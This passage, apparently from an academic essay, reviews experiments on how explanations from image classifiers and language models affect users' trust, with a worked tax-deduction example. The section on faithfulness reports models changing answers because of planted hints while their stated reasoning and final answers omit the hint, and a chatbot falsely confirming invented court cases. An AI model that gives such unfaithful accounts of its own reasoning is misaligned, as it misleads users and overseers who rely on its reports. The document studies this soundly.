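One proposed mechanism is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Khanna and colleagues tested this by calculating how accurate each student would have had to think the AI was for the change in her beliefs to make sense. If a student gives a diagnosis probability p, and an AI with accuracy μ then recommends it, her new probability should be

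pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

The 4 is there because the formula divides the AI's errors evenly among the other four diagnoses. If the AI is right 73.4% of the time, a student who starts at 40% should move to about 88%. If she moves to 95% instead, she is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time.

When the AI was right, students revised their beliefs as if it were accurate 83.9% of the time without explanations and 88.2% with them. When it was wrong, they did so as if it were accurate 75.8% of the time without explanations and 79.2% with them. They trusted the AI too much even without explanations, and explanations raised that trust by a few percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong. If students could judge the quality of the reasons, explanations should have lowered their trust when the AI was wrong.

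Khanna and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 finding by Graeber and colleagues that when people explain things to each other, the explanations help true claims spread more than false ones. People tend to give richer explanations for correct answers, but the AI's explanations were about equally rich for correct and incorrect answers, so the students may have had little basis for telling them apart. As the worked example from decision theory showed, explanations that look equally convincing for all outputs give even an ideal reasoner no reason to change her confidence.

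A second possibility is that people pay too little attention. After a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues worried that someone reading a book review could stop at a highlighted first sentence of praise and miss a damning conclusion. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse, spent less time and clicked less often than those with a 75% accurate one. The experiment wasn't about explanations, but if explanations make an AI seem more competent, they could have the same effect.

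Inattention can't be the only cause, however. In the 2026 experiment with explanations by a language model, people who saw the most persuasive kind took much longer to respond but were no more accurate. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that a convincing explanation can also give people the kind of false understanding that Babic and colleagues described.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people project their own reasoning onto the AI. Before seeing an explanation, they expect it to classify an image as they would. They then compare its saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label. In symbols,

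P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

P(c | x) is how likely the user thinks the AI is to give image x the label c, and p(e | c, x) is how likely she would be to offer the map e as her own explanation of that label. Suppose she is 70% confident that the AI will label a picture "toaster" and 30% confident that it will choose "quill". If she then sees a map that she would be four times as likely to draw for a quill as for a toaster, her confidence in "quill" should rise to (4 × 0.3)/(4 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 63%.

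To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 images and asked which of two labels an AI had chosen. The AI had misclassified 59 of them, but people who saw no explanations expected it to be right 73% of the time because they found the images easy. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label. The researchers applied the theory to these markings and the first group's expectations to predict the answers of people who saw the AI's maps. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual answers.

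A doctor who reasons this way will be reassured by a heat map that highlights a mole's irregular border, because she would have pointed there too. An unexpected map should make her suspicious, which seems inconsistent with how the clinicians responded to highlighted bones. But the clinicians had to diagnose a difficult patient and may not have known which areas they would have highlighted themselves, whereas participants in the image experiment only had to guess the AI's answer to an easy question.

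### When explanations helped

In the image experiment, the maps helped people recognise the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a map were about 14 points better at predicting its answer, and when it was right they were about three points worse. Maps made the predictions less accurate for 33 of the 89 images. The participants could usually see what was in the picture, so they noticed when a map highlighted the wrong object.

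Bansal and colleagues similarly found that, when the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its recommendation improved participants' accuracy by 5%, although explanations had the opposite effect on the other two tasks. Most people working alone were right about the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

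These results fit the maze experiments, in which an explanation helped when it made an error easy to see. They also give some support to the claim that users who can make use of an explanation can often judge the case on their own. But a user who usually defers to the AI may not look for mistakes she could recognise, and an odd explanation could prompt her to look. The clinicians with the biased models show, though, that users can't be relied on to respond to such a prompt.

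Explanations can also help people who start out wrong. Medical students who began with the wrong diagnosis and then received correct advice assigned 74.6 points to the right diagnosis when the advice came without reasons and 88.4 when it came with them. This is valuable if the AI is usually right and the students would otherwise be too stubborn. A track record could in principle have the same effect, but people respond weakly to accuracy figures, which suggests that they may find reasons easier to act on.

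How much people like an explanation is a poor indicator of whether it helps them. In an experiment with 118 participants, described in the review of medical imaging, counterfactual explanations produced more understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME and another attribution method. Those ratings are useful to a designer, but a user can be highly satisfied with an explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

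### What behaviour can show about justification

These experiments measure whether people form true beliefs or make correct decisions, not whether they have good reasons for them. A student who copies every AI recommendation because it is written in confident medical language will be right about as often as the AI. On a simple reliabilist view, her beliefs may be justified if the AI is accurate enough. On an internalist view, she needs some reason to think the AI is accurate, and her answers alone don't show whether she has one.

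A user can also have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be wrong. For example, a doctor might trust a classifier because of a sound validation study, not knowing that a faulty update has broken her copy. An experiment would record her error but not her good reasons.

A clinician who saw a heat map highlighting bones had evidence against the prediction, even if she didn't recognise it as such. Her accuracy score doesn't show whether she was still justified in believing the prediction. Some philosophers would say she wasn't, because she should have recognised the evidence, while others would say that evidence counts only once the person appreciates it.

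Experiments can measure how reliable a way of forming beliefs is, such as believing a classifier's labels after looking at its heat maps. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) connect such experiments with computational reliabilism by treating a record of complementary performance as one indicator that a person and an AI together form a reliable process. This indicator can help a patient or regulator decide whether to accept the results.

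Ferrario and colleagues stress the limits of this indicator. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI about the patient in front of her. It also shows only whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. If the person is right 40% of the time, the AI 45% and the two together 50%, they have achieved complementary performance, but nobody should believe their conclusions, because they are wrong half the time.

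Even as measurements of reliability, the results may not carry over to ordinary work. Half of the AI predictions in the *JAMA* experiment came from biased models, and many participants in the other experiments were online workers who saw an unfamiliar system for less than half an hour. A dermatologist who uses one classifier for years might learn which of its heat maps to distrust, or she might stop looking at them.

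Researchers could learn more about why people accept outputs by changing the explanations while keeping the outputs the same. For example, they could attach a heat map from a different patient's photograph. If doctors accepted just as many labels, the map's content could hardly have justified their belief. If doctors accepted fewer, they would at least be responding to the content, but researchers would still need to check whether the maps that convinced doctors came with correct labels more often than the maps that didn't.

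## When language models explain their own answers

A language model produces its answer and its explanation in the same way, by predicting one fragment of text after another, whereas a heat map is computed separately from the label it explains. Feature attribution is also possible for language models. Unlike self-explanations, the methods described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) delete or mask words in a question and measure how much the output changes.

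A language model may explain its answer after giving it. It may also write chain-of-thought reasoning before it answers. Users of commercial chatbots often don't see that reasoning in full. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appears to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

Suppose Marta, a self-employed translator, buys a laptop for €900. She asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the whole price from this year's income, and adds that a friend thinks she can. The chatbot answers "yes" and explains that section 12 of her country's (invented) tax code lets self-employed people deduct equipment costing less than €1,000 in the year they buy it.

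### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that Marta has not received an explanation of the chatbot's answer. When asked to explain an answer it has given, the model runs again and predicts text that fits the request. An account of how the answer arose would have to draw on facts about the training data, the model's parameters or its internal activity, and Sarkar holds that the model can't consult these while it writes. The same is true when the user requests the answer and the explanation together. The explanation is therefore an output like any other, with no special authority about where the answer came from. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

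He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

Sarkar's claim that an accurate self-explanation is theoretically impossible is too strong. When a language model of the usual design writes an explanation, it reuses internal signals it computed for the earlier text, so some information about how the answer arose could reach the explanation. Reasoning that comes before an answer can also influence it directly. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut short or altered the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure how accurate self-explanations are. But Sarkar is right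 that a user can't assume an explanation is accurate just because the model wrote it.

### Report or argument

Marta can read the sentence about section 12 as a report that the model answered "yes" because of section 12, or as an argument that section 12 makes her laptop deductible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between explaining why the model gave an answer and explaining why the answer is correct.

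The report can be false while the argument is sound. The friend's opinion might have tipped the model towards "yes", even though section 12 does allow the deduction. The report can also be true while the argument is bad, for instance if the model relied on section 12 but parliament repealed it last year. Only the report has to be faithful to be useful, because section 12 has the same legal effect whatever led the model to mention it.

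People often confuse a language model's explanation of an answer with the process that produced the answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine thought its responses included somewhat faithful accounts of that process, especially if the responses contained sources or numbered steps. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this.

Explanations can give people a misleading impression that they understand how an AI reached its answer. In an experiment, Palod and colleagues asked people whether various explanations had helped them understand this. People said yes 56.5% of the time for the model's actual reasoning and 83% of the time for arguments that a different model had written afterwards.

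### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

To test whether a model's explanation accurately reports what influenced its answer, researchers need to know at least one influence, so they usually plant one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints that had affected their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

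Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as coming from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged relying on the hint.

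The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and only 35.5% for a claim that the model itself had given the same answer before. The newest of these models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

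The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. Classifying the same reasoning with a different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The explanations users see are much less informative than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword analysis, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as a sign that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and mostly argue for the chosen option.

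This matters to Marta because she wants to know whether the chatbot's answer is independent of her friend's opinion. If the explanation mentioned the friend, she would know not to treat the answer as a second opinion. If it doesn't, she learns much less. Suppose that in 30% of conversations like hers, the friend's opinion determines the answer, and that explanations never mention the friend otherwise. Using Young's average rate for final answers, the probability that the friend's opinion determined an answer that doesn't mention it is

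(0.3 × 0.714) / (0.3 × 0.714 + 0.7) ≈ 0.23

Her suspicion should fall only from 30% to 23%. If she could read the full reasoning and it didn't mention the friend either, her suspicion should fall to about 5%.

Models may also fail to report influences that led them to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If Marta's friend is right, the chatbot may repeat his opinion but attribute it to the tax code, which would make her more confident than she should be.

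Planted hints can reveal only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for inconsistencies in models' responses to ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue for "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

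### Whether arguments expose wrong answers

If Marta reads the explanation as an argument, she can ignore all this and judge whether it is a good one. But she shouldn't rely on its coherence. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on two technical tasks. When the models adjusted how a compiler turns code into machine instructions, their changes often worked even though they had misidentified the reason. When they adjusted the settings for training another model, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true.

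Kim and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people's answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. They got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, and it supplied a justification for all 12 questions in the study. Some responses also had links to real and mostly accurate sources.

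| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. None of this made people very accurate. Someone who always agreed with Theta would have scored 50%. The questions were deliberately hard, and people found many of the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones.

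People noticed some bad arguments. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. With only three such questions, something else about them could explain the gap, but several participants mentioned the figures for Brazil.

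### Sources that few people open

A source can help Marta more than the chatbot's own argument because its authority doesn't depend on the chatbot, but only if she reads it. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful people open more sources.

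Citations can make an answer seem more credible than it is, even when people don't read the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached zero, one or five citations to the answers. Some of the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust further. They checked the citations for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had any.

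Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by showing the documents on the same screen as the answer. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but relied on them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

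In an early trial without a time limit, several people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then limited participants to five minutes per claim and changed the task so that they had to consider the AI's verdict. People with enough time and the evidence in front of them may not need the AI's argument.

### Readers who can follow the argument

Palod and colleagues gave school leavers problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. The participants knew some science but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people.

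| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures fit this conclusion for one-sided arguments, which made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But the full reasoning made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. The group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though with so few participants, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. Sarkar had similarly recommended that a chatbot, when asked to explain an answer,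 should say that it can't explain its own behaviour and then give arguments for and against the answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides stronger evidence that a model's arguments can help. In its experiment, people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, which the researchers had chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. With the explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 27.5% without them. Explanations written by a human expert raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

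Each group had just 20 people, and even those who saw the model's explanations failed to correct most of its mistakes. Still, one would expect this result if people judged the arguments on their merits. A logic question contains everything needed to assess an argument about it. In the same researchers' experiment with visual puzzles, people did not do significantly better with the model's explanations than with its answers alone.

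The layout of an argument also affects how easily people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in solutions written by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. When solutions began with a plan, they located the error only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet the solutions with plans were the most popular format. These participants knew they were looking for errors, but someone asking a chatbot about tax may not be looking for them.

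Missing information is harder to notice than a false step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether a language model's reasoning about a moral situation contained an error. People noticed 69% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations. Confident wording made them less likely to notice errors. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning that they hadn't altered, and found that omissions were the most common type of error.

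### Whether arguments justify belief

The general argument that explanations add little relies on the premise that even a faithful explanation identifies only what led the model to its output. That premise doesn't apply to a self-explanation read as an argument, because the chatbot's explanation to Marta is then about tax law. She has to establish that section 12 exists, applies to her, and isn't overridden by another rule, but she doesn't have to establish that the explanation is faithful. She may be able to read section 12 even if she couldn't have found it among hundreds of others, so the chatbot can help her reach a justified belief that she wouldn't have reached alone.

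This is a real exception, but she benefits from having something to check, as with a marked path through a maze, rather than from learning how the model reached its answer.

As with any other explanation, if a reader can't judge the argument, being convinced by it is evidence that the answer is right only if he is convinced more often when answers are right than when they are wrong. The difference may be small. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of tax questions correctly, and the reader is convinced by 90% of its arguments for right answers and 80% of its arguments for wrong ones. When an argument convinces him, the probability that the answer is right is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.16), or about 82%, which is two percentage points higher than he could have inferred from the chatbot's record.

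Many users fall between these two cases. People without specialist knowledge can compare two population figures or follow the steps of a logic puzzle. They can use a self-explanation more easily than a heat map because the self-explanation is in ordinary language and they can check many of its claims separately.

They can't easily check whether the argument is complete. Suppose another section of the tax code excludes equipment that people also use privately, and Marta watches films on her laptop. Every sentence in the chatbot's explanation could be true, including its description of section 12, but she still couldn't deduct the full price. To find this out, she would have to search the rest of the code or ask someone who knows it.
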